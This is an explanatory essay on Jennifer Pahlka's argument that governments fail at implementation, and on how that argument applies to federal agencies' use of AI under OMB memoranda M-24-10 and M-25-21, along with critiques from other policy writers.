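# Jennifer Pahlka's "Recoding America" and whether governments can carry out AI policy

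## Pahlka and the argument of "Recoding America"

*Recoding America* is a 2023 book by Jennifer Pahlka, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, about why American government so often fails to achieve the goals of its laws. Pahlka argues that government struggles more with carrying out policies than with choosing them. Her cases come from benefits offices, military software and federal hiring. She has since made the same argument about government's own use of artificial intelligence, and other writers have used or disputed it in asking whether officials can carry out AI laws and presidential orders.

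Two terms recur in this debate. Implementation is everything between the signing of a law or order and its effect on people, including guidance, hiring, purchasing, software and enforcement. State capacity is a government's ability to achieve its policy goals. In an interview with Geoff Kabaservice (2023), *How government can succeed in the digital age, with Jennifer Pahlka*, Pahlka said she thought the words "state capacity" appeared nowhere in the book, but that the book argued for state capacity.

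Pahlka is, by her own account, neither a programmer nor a designer. She ran conferences for video game developers and later for web companies, and was shocked by the contrast between how those companies built software and how Washington bought it. In 2009 she founded Code for America, a nonprofit that placed technologists with local governments for a year. It later rebuilt California's online application for food assistance. According to Fortune (2025), the application used to require a computer and take 45 minutes, and now takes under ten minutes on a phone.

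Another Code for America project illustrates the book's argument. When California legalized marijuana, it made hundreds of thousands of people eligible to clear old convictions from their records. Pahlka told Kabaservice that a year later there had been 23 applications. Applicants had to collect forms from one office, fill in others, go to court and take the papers back to the first office. Officials could have found and changed the convictions in a database without any application, but it was nobody's job to notice this.

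Pahlka joined the Obama White House in 2013. She came up with the idea for the US Digital Service, a White House unit that lends technologists to federal agencies. She also helped fix HealthCare.gov, the government's health insurance website, after its failed launch. In 2020 Governor Gavin Newsom appointed her to a task force on California's unemployment agency, which could not keep up with a tenfold rise in claims. She is now a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, and sits on the board of the Recoding America Fund, which she helped start in 2025.

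In all these places, Pahlka found that people who write policy rank above those who carry it out and seldom hear from them. Policymakers leave implementation to "less important people," as she put it in WBUR's *'Recoding America' author Jennifer Pahlka on how we can reshape our government* (2024). She calls the result a waterfall, a term from software development. In a waterfall project, the team gathers requirements, designs, builds and tests in strict order without going back, so whatever the builders learn comes too late to change the plan. Pahlka told the newsletter Statecraft in 2024 that government as a whole works like this. Legislators hand a law to agencies, agencies write regulations, and the people who build the form or the website sit at the bottom with no way to send feedback up. At HealthCare.gov, staff had suggested opening the site to a limited group and sending complicated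 cases to call centers, but they were told this was not possible. The site was meant to serve everyone at once, and it served eight people on its first day.

### The cascade of rigidity

A waterfall stops information from travelling up. Pahlka also has a more specific claim about what happens to rules on the way down.

Pahlka uses the phrase "cascade of rigidity" for the way flexible rules harden into strict ones as each layer of the federal hierarchy interprets them. The process begins when Congress passes a law or the president issues an executive order, a binding instruction to federal agencies that a later president can revoke. The White House Office of Management and Budget may then issue an OMB memorandum, which is guidance on how agencies should carry out the law or order. Departments write their own policies from that guidance, bureaus write narrower ones, and contracting officers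 turn the result into requirements. Pahlka explains the phrase in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity* (2024). *Culture eats policy* (2023), which she adapted from the book, doesn't use the phrase but describes the same process, in which the words of a law descend the hierarchy, "becoming more rigid with every step."

Her fullest example is software for GPS satellites. The Air Force had hired the defense contractor Raytheon to write a new ground control system, known as OCX, and the work was late and over budget. Matthew Weaver of the US Digital Service went to help and found, among other problems, that data moving between the satellites and the ground stations arrived too slowly for the stations to do their calculations. Raytheon's engineers were using a simple protocol for sending such data that comes with almost every operating system. But they then recoded the data into another format,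 fed it through a large piece of software called an enterprise service bus, and reversed the whole process to hand the data back to the simple protocol. The engineers knew this was a terrible idea, but they believed the law required it.

Pahlka follows the supposed requirement down from Congress:

1. The Clinger-Cohen Act of 1996 told each agency to have an "Information Technology Architecture," meaning a general plan for its systems. Neither this act nor any other law explicitly required a service bus.
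2. To coordinate the agencies' plans, a council of federal chief information officers wrote the Federal Enterprise Architecture, a 434-page document released in 1999. It mentions the service bus five times, always in charts or diagrams of components that could help systems work together.
3. The Department of Defense derived its own architecture from the federal one, and the Air Force derived another from the department's. At each step the bus looked a little more like an instruction.
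4. Contracting officers, working from the Air Force document, wrote the bus into Raytheon's contract.

Weaver pointed out that the component was only a suggestion, but it stayed because removing it would have taken the agreement of dozens of people. Any one of them could refuse, and most had no way to judge whether a service bus was good or bad. Pahlka calls this a vetocracy, a system in which many parties can each stop an action and none can approve it alone.

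The officials had some basis for the requirement. By Pahlka's own account, the federal document did require a "service-oriented architecture" and defined that in terms of a service bus, so a cautious reader could reasonably have taken the diagrams for an order. Poor drafting near the top was therefore to blame as well as timid reading further down.

The bus was also not the only reason the program failed. The Space Force, which took over GPS from the Air Force, cancelled OCX in April 2026. By then it had cost about $6.27 billion, against an earlier projection of $3.7 billion, and was ten years behind schedule, according to Breaking Defense's *Space Force kills OCX GPS ground control system, citing insurmountable challenges* (2026). The U.S. Space Force's *USSF terminates program for the Global Positioning System Next Generation Operational Control* (2026) attributes the cancellation to problems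 "across a broad range of capability areas" that emerged when testers ran the system with the rest of GPS. Pahlka had described the data delay as one of a few things holding the project back. Her example explains how one absurd requirement survived, but it does not fully explain why the program failed.

### Why everyone asks for more

Each office in the GPS story was trying to please the one above it, and nobody was lazy or hostile. Pahlka argues that this goes wrong because civil servants answer to two systems of accountability at once. Politicians hold them to results. Congressional committees held ten hearings on HealthCare.gov in a single month, while the witnesses were working day and night to repair it. Inspectors general, auditors and the agency itself hold the same people to procedure. The hearings are humiliating, but legislators cannot fire a career official or block a promotion,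 whereas a finding that someone broke procedure can lead to either. One technology leader at the Department of Veterans Affairs told Pahlka that if the higher-ups asked for a concrete boat, his team would build one, because then the sinking would not be his fault.

These incentives affect how agencies apply the Federal Information Security Management Act (FISMA). Under FISMA, government software teams have a list of about 300 security controls, from which a competent team should pick the ones that suit its system. Pahlka writes that in practice, teams routinely have to apply all 300 before they can launch anything. She explained why to Kabaservice. Suppose a good security chief chooses 25 controls and plans to spend the remaining time on testing. The managers who must approve the plan cannot tell whether those are the right 25, but they know they will be blamed if a 26th turns out to have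 mattered. So they ask for all 300, and the project loses months or sometimes years. That time comes mostly out of testing, which would have protected the system best.

Pahlka concludes that a well-written security law makes government systems less secure. She bases this on what technologists have told her, not on a count of breaches. Her account of the incentive is stronger, because it doesn't assume that anyone has bad motives or is unusually stupid. The person who signs off bears the risk of leaving a control out, while someone else bears the burden of putting it in.

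She sees the same hardening in federal hiring, which has little to do with software. Since 1883, laws have required agencies to hire on merit. Personnel offices have come to treat expert judgment as a source of bias, so a generalist compares the wording of each résumé with the job posting, and applicants then rate their own skills. Jack Cable, a 17-year-old who had beaten about 600 other researchers in a Pentagon contest to find security flaws, applied for a job there and failed the first screen. A personnel officer advised him to sell computers at Best Buy for a few years and try again. The merit principles do not bar experts from screening applicants, and a pilot that let them do so produced better hires.

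Pahlka calls the cascade "the predominant dynamic" in government, but her cases cannot establish how common it is. She picked them herself, and she or her colleagues took part in many of them. The GPS story is her adaptation of Weaver's own write-up. Such cases can show that the cascade exists and how it moves from one document to the next. Measuring how often it happens would require sampling rules without knowing how they turned out, then counting those that were still flexible when they reached the lowest level. A troubleshooter whom agencies call in to failing projects will rarely see rules that stayed flexible.

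Her own interviews suggest that the hardening may vary. Other software teams told her that they left the service bus out and pretended to have one if anybody asked. In her reading, a team can drop such a requirement when no one is checking, but gets stuck with it once the project attracts heavy oversight. That would make the cascade a problem of closely watched projects more than of government in general.

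Pahlka gives figures only for hiring. In her Senate testimony, *Jennifer Pahlka on harnessing AI to improve government services and customer experience* (2024), she said that 90% of competitive federal job announcements relied solely on a generalist's résumé review and the applicant's self-assessment, and that half of all hiring actions failed. So the practice is widespread in hiring, but the figures don't show how much of it the cascade caused, and they don't cover other fields.

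### Rules that nobody removes

Pahlka's second cause of failure is that rules accumulate and almost nobody removes them, which causes problems even when nobody misreads a rule. At California's unemployment agency, one of her colleagues kept questioning a claims processor who apologized for not knowing the answers because he was "the new guy." He had been there 17 years, and he said the people who really understood the program had been there 25 years or more. The program dates to the Social Security Act of 1935, and Pahlka told the Senate that close to 10,000 pages of regulations now govern it. In a 2026 interview, ChinaTalk's *Jen Pahlka*, she put New Jersey's active unemployment regulations at 7,119 pages.

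Pahlka found that difficult claims piled up in California because only the most experienced staff were able or allowed to handle them. Most observers had blamed the state's old computer code, but the automated part of the system, which ran on that code, paid straightforward claims fairly quickly. The state then hired about 5,000 new workers, who could do almost nothing with the difficult claims and took up experienced staff's time with questions. Pahlka told Kabaservice that every new hire slowed the work down.

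This detail is more telling than the page counts, which measure the length of the rules and not the trouble they cause. It also distinguishes this problem from the cascade. Putting more technical experts into the chain of approvals might have freed the GPS engineers from their service bus, but it would not have helped the claims processor, who was reading the rules correctly but had too many of them.

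In *The How We Need Now* (2024), Pahlka and her British co-author, Andrew Greenway, attribute the growth to what they call the tyranny of tiny decisions. Each safeguard is a sensible response to a possible risk, so it is hard to argue for removing any one of them, but together they are unworkable. The Defense Department's main purchasing framework began at seven pages and now runs to more than 2,000. Pahlka and Greenway also blame lawsuits, and Pahlka has come to accept that even plainly bad rules have groups that defend them. Accounts of the problem that focus more on politics treat this last point as central.

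### The remedies

Pahlka and Greenway published their program in December 2024 for the incoming Trump administration and Congress, with recommendations in four groups. The first is to hire the right people and fire the wrong ones, which means reforming the civil service and shifting the balance between staff who build things and staff who check them. The second is to cut procedure by clearing out old rules and giving opponents fewer openings to sue. The third is to invest in digital infrastructure and change how Congress pays for software. Congress now tends to fund a large project with an end date, after which the team disbands and the system decays until the next costly modernization. Pahlka and Greenway would instead fund a standing team that keeps improving the product.

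The fourth group is meant to "close the loop," so that what implementers learn can change the policy. Pahlka and Greenway's example is a 2015 Medicare law that let small medical practices report their data together as "virtual groups." Agency staff read this as an order to build a social network for doctors. A staffer on loan from the US Digital Service doubted that reading, broke protocol by asking the House's legislative lawyers directly, and learned that Congress had not intended it. In Britain, departments have an official way to adjust existing law. They draft minor changes, which Parliament can accept or reject but not amend, and about 3,500 of these pass in a year.

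Much of this program depends on a contrast between two ways of governing agencies. One uses mandates, which order an agency to do something, and constraints, which set what it must not do or must do first. Pahlka prefers enablement, which means giving agencies the people, money and freedom to reach a goal, often by removing rules. She told Statecraft that when congressional staff ask her which new mandates to impose, she asks how the existing ones are working. The usual objection is that many agencies need tight rules because they lack good teams. Pahlka agrees that many lack good teams but answers that constraint never builds the missing skill. That may be true over ten years, but it is less help to an official who must decide this month how far to trust a weak team.

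The Recoding America Fund exists because Pahlka's ideas lacked a constituency, as people kept telling her on her book tour. It launched in October 2025 with a plan to raise $120 million and spend it over six years, according to FedScoop's *In the age of DOGE, new venture aims war chest at government efficacy*, and its staff includes former aides to both parties. The Fund wants government to have the right people, doing the right work, with systems that fit the purpose, and it wants agencies to test and learn as they go. So far it has worked mostly with states, and StateScoop reports that it has joined a $10 million round of grants for state benefits systems. Michael Leahy, Maryland's former chief information officer, welcomed the Fund but told FedScoop he would reserve judgment, partly because people disagree about who the "right" people are and what the "right" work is.

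## Pahlka's case for building capacity before adding AI rules

Pahlka began applying this diagnosis to AI in late 2023, while the White House was drafting rules for federal agencies. She co-signed a letter about the draft that November, testified to a Senate committee in January 2024, and made the full argument that September in *AI meets the cascade of rigidity*. She writes there that her concern is "exclusively the use of AI within government operations," so the argument does not cover laws that regulate AI companies. She also told the senators that AI safety experts were better suited than she was to discuss constraints on the technology.

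In her testimony, Pahlka argued that how well government used AI would depend on whether agencies had people who understood the agencies' systems, the goals of the policy and the technology, and whether those people had time to do the work. It would not depend on how much Congress constrained agencies. Congress could restrict them heavily and still get the harms it feared, or push them to adopt AI quickly and still miss the benefits. Her essay compares the usual approach to obsessing over car safety features while neglecting to teach anyone to drive.

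Pahlka told the Senate that President Biden's order on AI struck "a reasonable balance," and she writes in the essay that government needs constraints on AI. But she expects a risk-averse agency with new rules to leave AI unused where it would have helped, and she thinks this is more likely than reckless use.

That matters only if the present system is bad enough to be worth changing. Pahlka told the Senate that one in six eligibility decisions for food assistance is wrong in substance, and that 44% are wrong if procedural errors count too. The November letter from Stanford RegLab (2023), a research group that works with agencies on data science, adds that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still had people typing in figures from paper tax returns and had a backlog of 10.2 million. These numbers show that human processing is poor, but not that AI would do better. Pahlka accepts that badly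 applied AI could make things worse.

### What the order asked of agencies

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It included a requirement that OMB write guidance on agencies' own use of AI, and OMB released a draft, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two days later. The draft set minimum practices for AI that affected people's safety or rights. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as a basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on someone's civil rights, equal opportunities or access to services, including government benefits.

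Before using either kind of AI, an agency would have to write an impact assessment, test the system in realistic conditions and get a review from an office that had not helped to build it. For rights-impacting AI, the agency would also have to do the following:

- Consult affected groups as far as practicable and, if the feedback was negative, consider not using the AI.
- Test whether the AI performed differently across demographic groups. If the agency could not adequately reduce a harmful disparity, it should not use the tool.
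- Offer human review and a possible remedy to people who contested the AI's effect on them.
- Let people opt out in favor of a human alternative where practicable.

Agencies would have to stop using any AI that did not comply by August 1, 2024. However, each agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, responsible for its use of AI, who could waive a requirement that would raise risks overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations."

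### How the safeguards could become barriers

Pahlka calls these procedures thoughtful and desirable in the abstract, but she expected them to become more rigid as they passed down to agency staff, just like the GPS and security rules did.

Her best-known example is the mail. The Postal Service has used a form of AI to read addresses since the 1960s, and mail delivery is a government service. Under a literal reading of the draft, the Postal Service might have to let people opt out of machine reading or appeal against it, and switch off the machines until it had arranged this. Pahlka writes that such a pause would cripple the service. The letter acknowledges that this example is extreme, and the draft required opt-outs only where practicable. The letter's more realistic examples are tools that help staff but don't make decisions, such as software that makes scanned disability files searchable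 or flags possible errors in a draft decision. These tools all involve government benefits, so a nervous official could put any of them through the full procedure.

The letter's strongest argument is that few officials would want to grant the waivers that OMB could point to for such cases. An official who waives a requirement may face scrutiny or sanctions if something goes wrong, while one who insists on the full procedure takes little personal risk. The same incentive leads managers to demand all 300 security controls.

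Pahlka's prediction about public consultation has weaker support. She expects agencies to fall back on notice-and-comment rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule and considers public responses before making it final. She says this takes four years on average, citing the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, and calls a delay that long "a death sentence" for an AI project. But the average comes from 16 major rules that the auditors chose as case studies, and they warned that their information was limited. A footnote in the letter cites an estimate of one to two years for most rules.

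OMB's draft accepted user testing, feedback forms, public meetings or a general request for comments. It did not call for rulemaking or require any format that needed clearance under the Paperwork Reduction Act. OMB itself consulted on the draft for about five weeks and issued the final memorandum less than five months after the draft. Pahlka's four-year figure would apply only if agencies chose the slowest method because it was the one they knew.

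She has better evidence on the equity studies. An earlier Biden order had asked agencies for plans on racial equity, and 21 of the 25 agencies in one review reported serious problems getting the data. Privacy law limits how agencies link records, the Paperwork Reduction Act slows new surveys, and vendors sometimes control the data. Agencies would have to measure disparities using data that older rules and contracts made hard to get. The letter also objects that the draft ignored how unequal existing decisions already were. An agency might have to reject an AI tool because of a disparity the agency could not remove, even if decisions by its human staff produced a larger one.

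Pahlka reports one case in which AI guidance had already begun to harden. As the guidance spread, an official in charge of a health data program told researchers that certain programs submitting data to the agency could not use "algorithms." An algorithm is any step-by-step procedure for calculation, so the ban would have covered basic mathematical analysis. Pahlka thinks the official either did not know this or could not tell AI from other software and banned everything to be safe. She does not name the agency, and one short-lived ban is weak evidence of a pattern, but it shows that guidance can become broader as well as stricter as officials pass it down.

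### What the final memorandum changed

The final text is OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), numbered M-24-10. OMB explained its changes in a reply to commenters, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). Several of the changes match requests in the letter that Pahlka signed.

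| Subject | Draft, November 2023 | Final, March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI covered | Output is "a basis" for a significant decision or action | Output is "a principal basis" |
| Negative feedback | Agency must consider not using the AI | Agency should not use the AI if it judges that it would do more harm than good |
| Appeals | Human review for people who contest the AI's effect | Agencies can use the appeals processes they already have |
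| Opt-outs | Human alternative where practicable | The same, with exceptions for uses such as fraud detection and criminal investigations |
| Equity | Test for disparities across demographic groups | Focus on data to which the agency has ready access |
| Deadline | August 1, 2024 | December 1, 2024 |

Pahlka's essay came out six months after OMB's final memorandum but mentions only the change on negative feedback. She concedes that negative feedback no longer requires an agency to stop using a system, though she thinks a risk-averse agency might still treat it as a veto. She also argues against rules on appeals, opt-outs and equity data that OMB had already softened.

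OMB did tighten the rules on waivers, after some commenters complained that Chief AI Officers had too much discretion. In the final version, the officers had to certify every year that each waiver was still valid, and they could not delegate waiver decisions. Agencies had to publish a summary of each waiver with its justification. Officers faced similar requirements if they decided that a tool on OMB's list of presumed risks did not belong there.

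Each of these checks is a sensible precaution against abuse, but together they make exemptions more work and more visible. By the letter's reasoning, that makes officials less willing to grant them. M-24-10 fixed much of the wording that Pahlka's group disliked, but it did not address the incentive behind their main worry and may have strengthened it. The Trump administration replaced the memorandum in 2025.

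### Who would do the work

Pahlka writes that changing the guidance "just fiddles with the dials" between stricter and looser rules. She thinks the main problem is that agencies lack staff who can tell a risky use of AI from a harmless one and have the authority to act on that judgment.

In her testimony, Pahlka gives an example from an earlier change in technology. Jez Humble, an engineer at the federal technology office 18F, tried to buy cloud computing, where customers pay for however much computing power they use. The contracting officer could not invite bids without a fixed quantity. After more than two hours, the officer explained that when government orders 100 sandbags, it gets 100 sandbags. Humble eventually bought the service, but on worse terms than a private company would have got.

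Pahlka expects this way of buying to work even less well for AI, because an agency must keep testing an AI system after buying it. She told the senators that AI systems are "literally learning all the time," but most models in use are not, since developers usually train a model and then release a fixed version. Agencies still need to keep testing, though, because vendors often replace their models and a system built on one hospital's patients can perform very differently at another.

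Pahlka doubts that agencies can hire the people to do this testing. Jack Cable, the contest winner who failed the Pentagon's first screen, was hired only after increasingly senior officials intervened. His résumé listed the programming tools he had used, and the personnel officer did not see that they matched the job posting's general wording. Pahlka points out that rules meant to end patronage now favor applicants who know someone inside.

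The Biden administration announced an AI "talent surge" along with its order. The government's personnel office gave agencies direct hire authority for AI jobs, which let them skip some of the usual hiring steps. Pahlka told the Senate that this would help only a little, because agencies could not use it to hire from a shared pool of candidates and would need a separate process for each opening. By September she called the surge's results "middling," though she gave no figures.

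Pahlka thinks the deeper problem behind the weak results is that agencies don't know what they would use AI for. She disagrees with the usual explanation, which was pay. She told the Senate that OpenAI's million-dollar signing bonuses go to people who build models, whereas government mostly needs people who can use them, such as product managers and data engineers. California's unemployment agency had been working for eleven years on a plan to buy a replacement for its computer systems. Many people there understood the plan, but nobody understood how all the existing systems worked together. When officials like these want to know what AI could do for them, they ask a vendor and end up signing a contract instead of hiring someone.

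This is also why she expects much of a Chief AI Officer's work to be approving purchases and writing more guidance, which would make the officer "the next step in the cascade of rigidity." The duties in OMB's draft give her some support. Of the sixteen, seven concern managing risk, six coordination, and only three promoting innovation. But one of those three is to remove barriers to the responsible use of AI, which would have given an officer grounds to speed things up. The November letter supported creating the post but warned that the officers would need resources, authority and people as well as a title.

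As evidence that a project's success depends on capable staff, Pahlka cites two projects that, as far as she knows, did not use AI. The IRS put together an internal team to build Direct File, a free tax-filing tool, and 90% of users who answered a survey about the pilot rated it excellent or above average. The Department of Education relied on traditional contracts for its new student aid form and lost track of 70,000 emails containing proof of income. The comparison is loose, because a pilot can start small and the aid form had to serve students across the country at once.

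Pahlka recommends that Congress enable agencies to perform better. When a congressional office asked her how to force an agency to improve, she suggested asking what was holding it back. The agency had almost no control over its spending, because others had fixed the amount for each project far in advance. She proposed a working capital fund, a pool of money that an agency can draw on as needs arise, and the staff agreed. She says that this would not necessarily help the agency adopt AI, but that many such changes could lay a foundation for doing so.

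### Rules that AI cannot repeal

AI has improved a great deal since 2024, but Ann Lewis, who like Pahlka writes for the Niskanen Center, argues that better models do not make up for weak agencies. In *AI in government*, Lewis (2026) gives the example of federal retirement papers, which the government stores underground in Boyers, Pennsylvania. An AI tool could extract the data from scanned files, but if staff must still fetch and handle the paper, retirees will wait almost as long as before, however capable the model is.

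In the 2026 interview for ChinaTalk's *State Capacity for the AI Era*, Pahlka says AI makes it far easier to simplify New Jersey's 7,119 pages of unemployment regulations. AI can draft a shorter version, but only politicians can enact one. She thinks nobody has really tested whether they would, because nobody has shown them what the shorter version should look like. She had warned the Senate against the tempting alternative of keeping all the rules and using AI to navigate them, because humans might then no longer understand the programs they were supposed to govern.

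In the same interview, Pahlka admits that legislators often agree on a program's detailed rules because they do not agree on its goal. One may want a health program to keep people out of the emergency room, and another may want it to keep costs down. This is a problem for her remedy, because Congress can hardly leave an agency free to reach a goal that its members cannot agree on.

She also objects to a New York law that, in her summary, forbids changing a public servant's job because of AI. She understands the reasoning but fears that such laws will lock government into old ways of working before anyone knows what AI can do. She hopes that competition from neighboring states will force New York to reconsider. Unlike her complaint about the cascade, this objection is to the policy itself. If the law does what she describes, the legislature wanted that constraint, and an agency that obeys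 it is carrying out the policy as intended.

### Exemptions and shocks

In an April 2026 essay on the "Three Horizons" model of change, Pahlka argued that exemptions and rescue teams, including her own projects, can prolong a failing system. She made a similar argument in Conversations with Tyler's *Jennifer Pahlka on Reforming Government* (2025). She said the US Digital Service always had far less power than the purchasing rules and information officers already in place, and that reformers who create something new without dismantling the old only add another layer. Direct hire authority for AI jobs looks like such an exemption, since it let agencies avoid part of the normal hiring process without changing that process for anyone else. A working capital fund for a single agency has the same weakness.

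The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting effort led by Elon Musk that President Trump set up in January 2025, took the opposite approach and cut first. In the March 2025 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested to Pahlka that decades of orderly reform had failed, and that breaking things and rebuilding later might be the only method left. She agreed that government needed disruption and that earlier reformers had been too respectful of old institutions, and she had herself called for a shock to the Defense Department's budget. But she was not sure whether DOGE aimed to improve government or only to shrink it, and she thought some of its cuts were in the wrong places.

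Pahlka explained this by dividing an agency's effort into "go energy" and "stop energy." The Direct File team had go energy, but perhaps ten times as many people and rules could stop it. A reformer who makes cuts without first telling the two apart may remove the builders and leave the obstacles. She also worried about losing specialists whom government would struggle to bring back. Still, she thought Musk's circle was right to be shocked at how little technical skill agencies had in-house. She said she was sad that nobody had tried "responsible disruptive change" first, though when Cowen asked whether such a thing existed, she said she didn't know.

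## Other explanations of why AI policy fails in practice

Pahlka blames a shortage of capable people and too many rules. Other writers blame vague orders, safeguards that vary between agencies, politics, or the habit of leaving AI policy to the president. They often disagree with her less than it first appears.

### Vague orders and no money

In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked whether agencies had carried out two executive orders from Donald Trump's first term and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They could not confirm that agencies had met most of the requirements. They think agencies lacked expertise, staff and committed leaders, and that ambiguous orders made this worse.

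The 2019 order, for example, required AI plans from agencies with "regulatory authorities," but let a White House committee decide which agencies those were. The researchers asked a member of the committee and got no answer. The 2020 order required each agency to publish an AI use case inventory, a list of its AI systems and their purposes, but exempted AI embedded in common commercial products. That exemption arguably covers ChatGPT, even if an agency relies on it for something important. If an agency published no inventory, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had no AI or had ignored the order.

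Lawrence and colleagues want future orders to name the agencies and sub-agencies that must comply, define which systems count, and say what a missing answer means. If capacity is the problem, they want Congress to pay for technical staff. They also want senior officials to treat the requirements as a chance to plan rather than a formality.

Lawrence and colleagues have some evidence that attention from the top matters. After they released their findings in December 2022, several more agencies published inventories or explained why they had none. All but one belonged to a group whose financial management OMB oversees more closely. But these are also mostly large agencies, and researchers had just criticized them in public, so size or embarrassment could explain the response. Lawrence and colleagues also don't rule out other causes of the original neglect. For example, Trump signed the 2020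 order a month after losing the election, and agencies may not have expected it to last.

Pahlka could reply that a more precise order is still another order. But vagueness did harm in her own GPS story, where a loose suggestion became a contract requirement. In AI policy, vague orders often led to no action. The difference may be who was checking, since Raytheon's engineers had a contract to satisfy, while an agency could skip its inventory without much consequence. Naming the agencies and systems an order covers would help in both situations, because it establishes who must act without dictating how.

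Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who wrote the paper with Lawrence, also submitted the November 2023 letter to OMB with Pahlka, as she told ChinaTalk. Someone can consistently want an agency to list its AI tools and object to a full review of every tool on the list. Lawrence and colleagues themselves warn that "formal compliance itself is not the goal."

Lawrence and colleagues disagree with Pahlka about whether a reporting requirement improves a weak agency. They hope that writing a plan will make an agency think, while she expects an overworked agency to produce the document and carry on as before. Under the 2019 order, the Department of Health and Human Services wrote a detailed plan that built on strategic work it was already doing, and the Department of Energy submitted a form with "None" in every section. This pattern favors Pahlka's view, since the useful plan came from an agency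 that had already done the thinking.

### Uneven protection

Clara Langevin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank where Pahlka has also been a fellow, argues in *Who Governs Government AI?* (2026) that current federal guidance leaves too much of the work of protecting people from government AI's mistakes to each agency. One of her examples is a Medicare trial of AI in prior authorization, the approval step before the program pays for certain treatments. A mistaken flag could delay care that a patient needs.

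That guidance is OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), which replaced M-24-10 on April 3, 2025. OMB merged the old "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into "high-impact AI," meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies had a year to document their safeguards for high-impact AI. The two memoranda differ less than one would expect from their titles, but some of the differences matter to the people affected.

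| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-outs | Human alternative where practicable, with exceptions | Only in pilots, and only "when possible" |
| Monitoring | Ongoing, with human review and new tests at least once a year | Ongoing, with "periodic" human review and no annual minimum |
| Pilots | Encouraged as a last stage of testing, with safeguards | Exempt from the minimum practices if limited in scale and duration and certified by the Chief AI Officer, though agencies should apply the practices where practicable |
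| Waivers | Allowed if a practice would raise overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations | Same test |
| Notice | Agency must tell people when its use of AI leads to an adverse decision about them | No such requirement |

The test for waivers has the same wording in M-24-10 and M-25-21, though Langevin reads the newer version as broader and more permissive. OMB also kept its limits on delegating and renewing waivers, but it loosened a different exemption. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as deciding who gets benefits. Under M-24-10, only the Chief AI Officer could decide that a tool on the list did not belong there, after a documented risk assessment. Under M-25-21, another official can make that decision and notify the Chief AI Officer in writing.

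OMB also wants officials at "the lowest appropriate level" to accept the risks of using AI, so that agencies can move faster. But whoever accepts the risk must sign the impact assessment. If Pahlka is right about blame, signing could make that official more cautious.

Langevin agrees that agencies need latitude to judge risks, because a tool that helps diagnose patients can go wrong in different ways from one that screens benefit claims. She objects to letting each agency also design its own procedure for reviewing tools and granting waivers. She mainly contrasts the Department of Homeland Security with the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency (CSOSA), a small agency that supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, D.C.

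In the compliance plans agencies published in late 2025, Homeland Security described written risk assessments for waivers, central tracking and a yearly re-evaluation. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency was still working out how it would issue or track waivers, though it did not expect to need any. Yet algorithms that predict reoffending are among the most disputed uses of AI in government. Langevin fears that people's protection will depend more on an agency's resources than on the danger of its tools.

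Staff losses make this harder to fix. Langevin reports that the Biden administration's talent surge brought in at least 200 experts, but many were still on probation, and therefore easy to dismiss, when the Trump administration began cutting staff. About 317,000 federal workers left in 2025. The cuts also hit 18F and Homeland Security's AI Corps, and Langevin writes that it is now hard to tell where the government's AI talent is.

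Her comparison is limited because a compliance plan describes what an agency intends to do, and a well-organized department can still fall short. In 2022, Lawrence and colleagues found that Homeland Security's inventory left out the facial recognition system that its border agency uses on travelers.

Pahlka would probably say that CSOSA needs more people, and that a common procedure written with Homeland Security in mind would take up the time of the few it has. Langevin also wants more staff, and writes that a compliance plan is only as strong as the people and resources behind it. But Pahlka's reply overlooks a drawback of flexibility. CSOSA now has to invent its own waiver process, and a finished one from OMB might have saved it work. OMB has told its council of Chief AI Officers to develop shared templates, which could spare small agencies some of this work.

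They disagree about what a weak agency should do in the meantime. Langevin would hold it to a common minimum standard, while Pahlka worries more that the agency would then leave useful tools unused. The answer should probably depend on the tool. A long review seems the greater danger for software that makes scanned files searchable, but skipping a proper review seems worse if the software produces a score that could help send someone back to prison.

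### Vetoes outside the agencies

Even a capable agency can only carry out the laws it has. *How to Be a Policy Entrepreneur in the American Vetocracy* (2024) makes this point in a friendly review of Pahlka's book for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The reviewer, who belongs to what the essay calls Pahlka's camp, thinks better implementation is "necessary but not sufficient."

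The review uses two examples to show where Pahlka's approach works and where it reaches its limits. In 2014, California voters reduced thefts of less than $950 to misdemeanors and applied the change to old convictions. But criminal records do not list the value of what was stolen, so people had to search paper files for proof. Someone who knew the records could have noticed this problem before the vote.

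Power lines are a harder case. The review cites Princeton researchers who estimated that the United States could lose 80% of the emissions cuts expected from its 2022 climate law unless it more than doubled its pace of expanding transmission. Agencies could process applications faster, but unless Congress changed the law, a long line would still need approval from many local, state and federal bodies, any of which could hold out for a better deal.

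Congress finds that difficult because so many people can stop a bill. The review lists five sources of vetoes: the two chambers of Congress, the Senate filibuster, a separately elected president, a legal system that invites lawsuits, and the division of power between Washington and the states. Since 1981, one party has held the presidency, the House and a filibuster-proof Senate only once, for about seven months in 2009 and 2010. IFP therefore recommends using federal money to steer the states, limiting lawsuits, and attaching reforms to bills that Congress has to pass, as reformers did with some permitting changes in the 2023 debt-ceiling deal.

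Pahlka also uses the word "vetocracy," but to describe the dozens of people who could each keep the service bus in the GPS contract. In the review, senators, judges and governors hold the vetoes, and better management inside an agency will not remove them.

The review does not discuss AI, and its argument applies to some AI policies better than others. A federal law on AI companies would have to get past all five obstacles. OMB can write rules for agencies' own use of AI without a vote in Congress, and it states that its memorandum M-25-21 does not create rights or obligations for the public. Fewer outsiders can therefore block these rules, though OMB was worried enough about the courts to specify that the rest of the memorandum should stand if a judge suspended one part.

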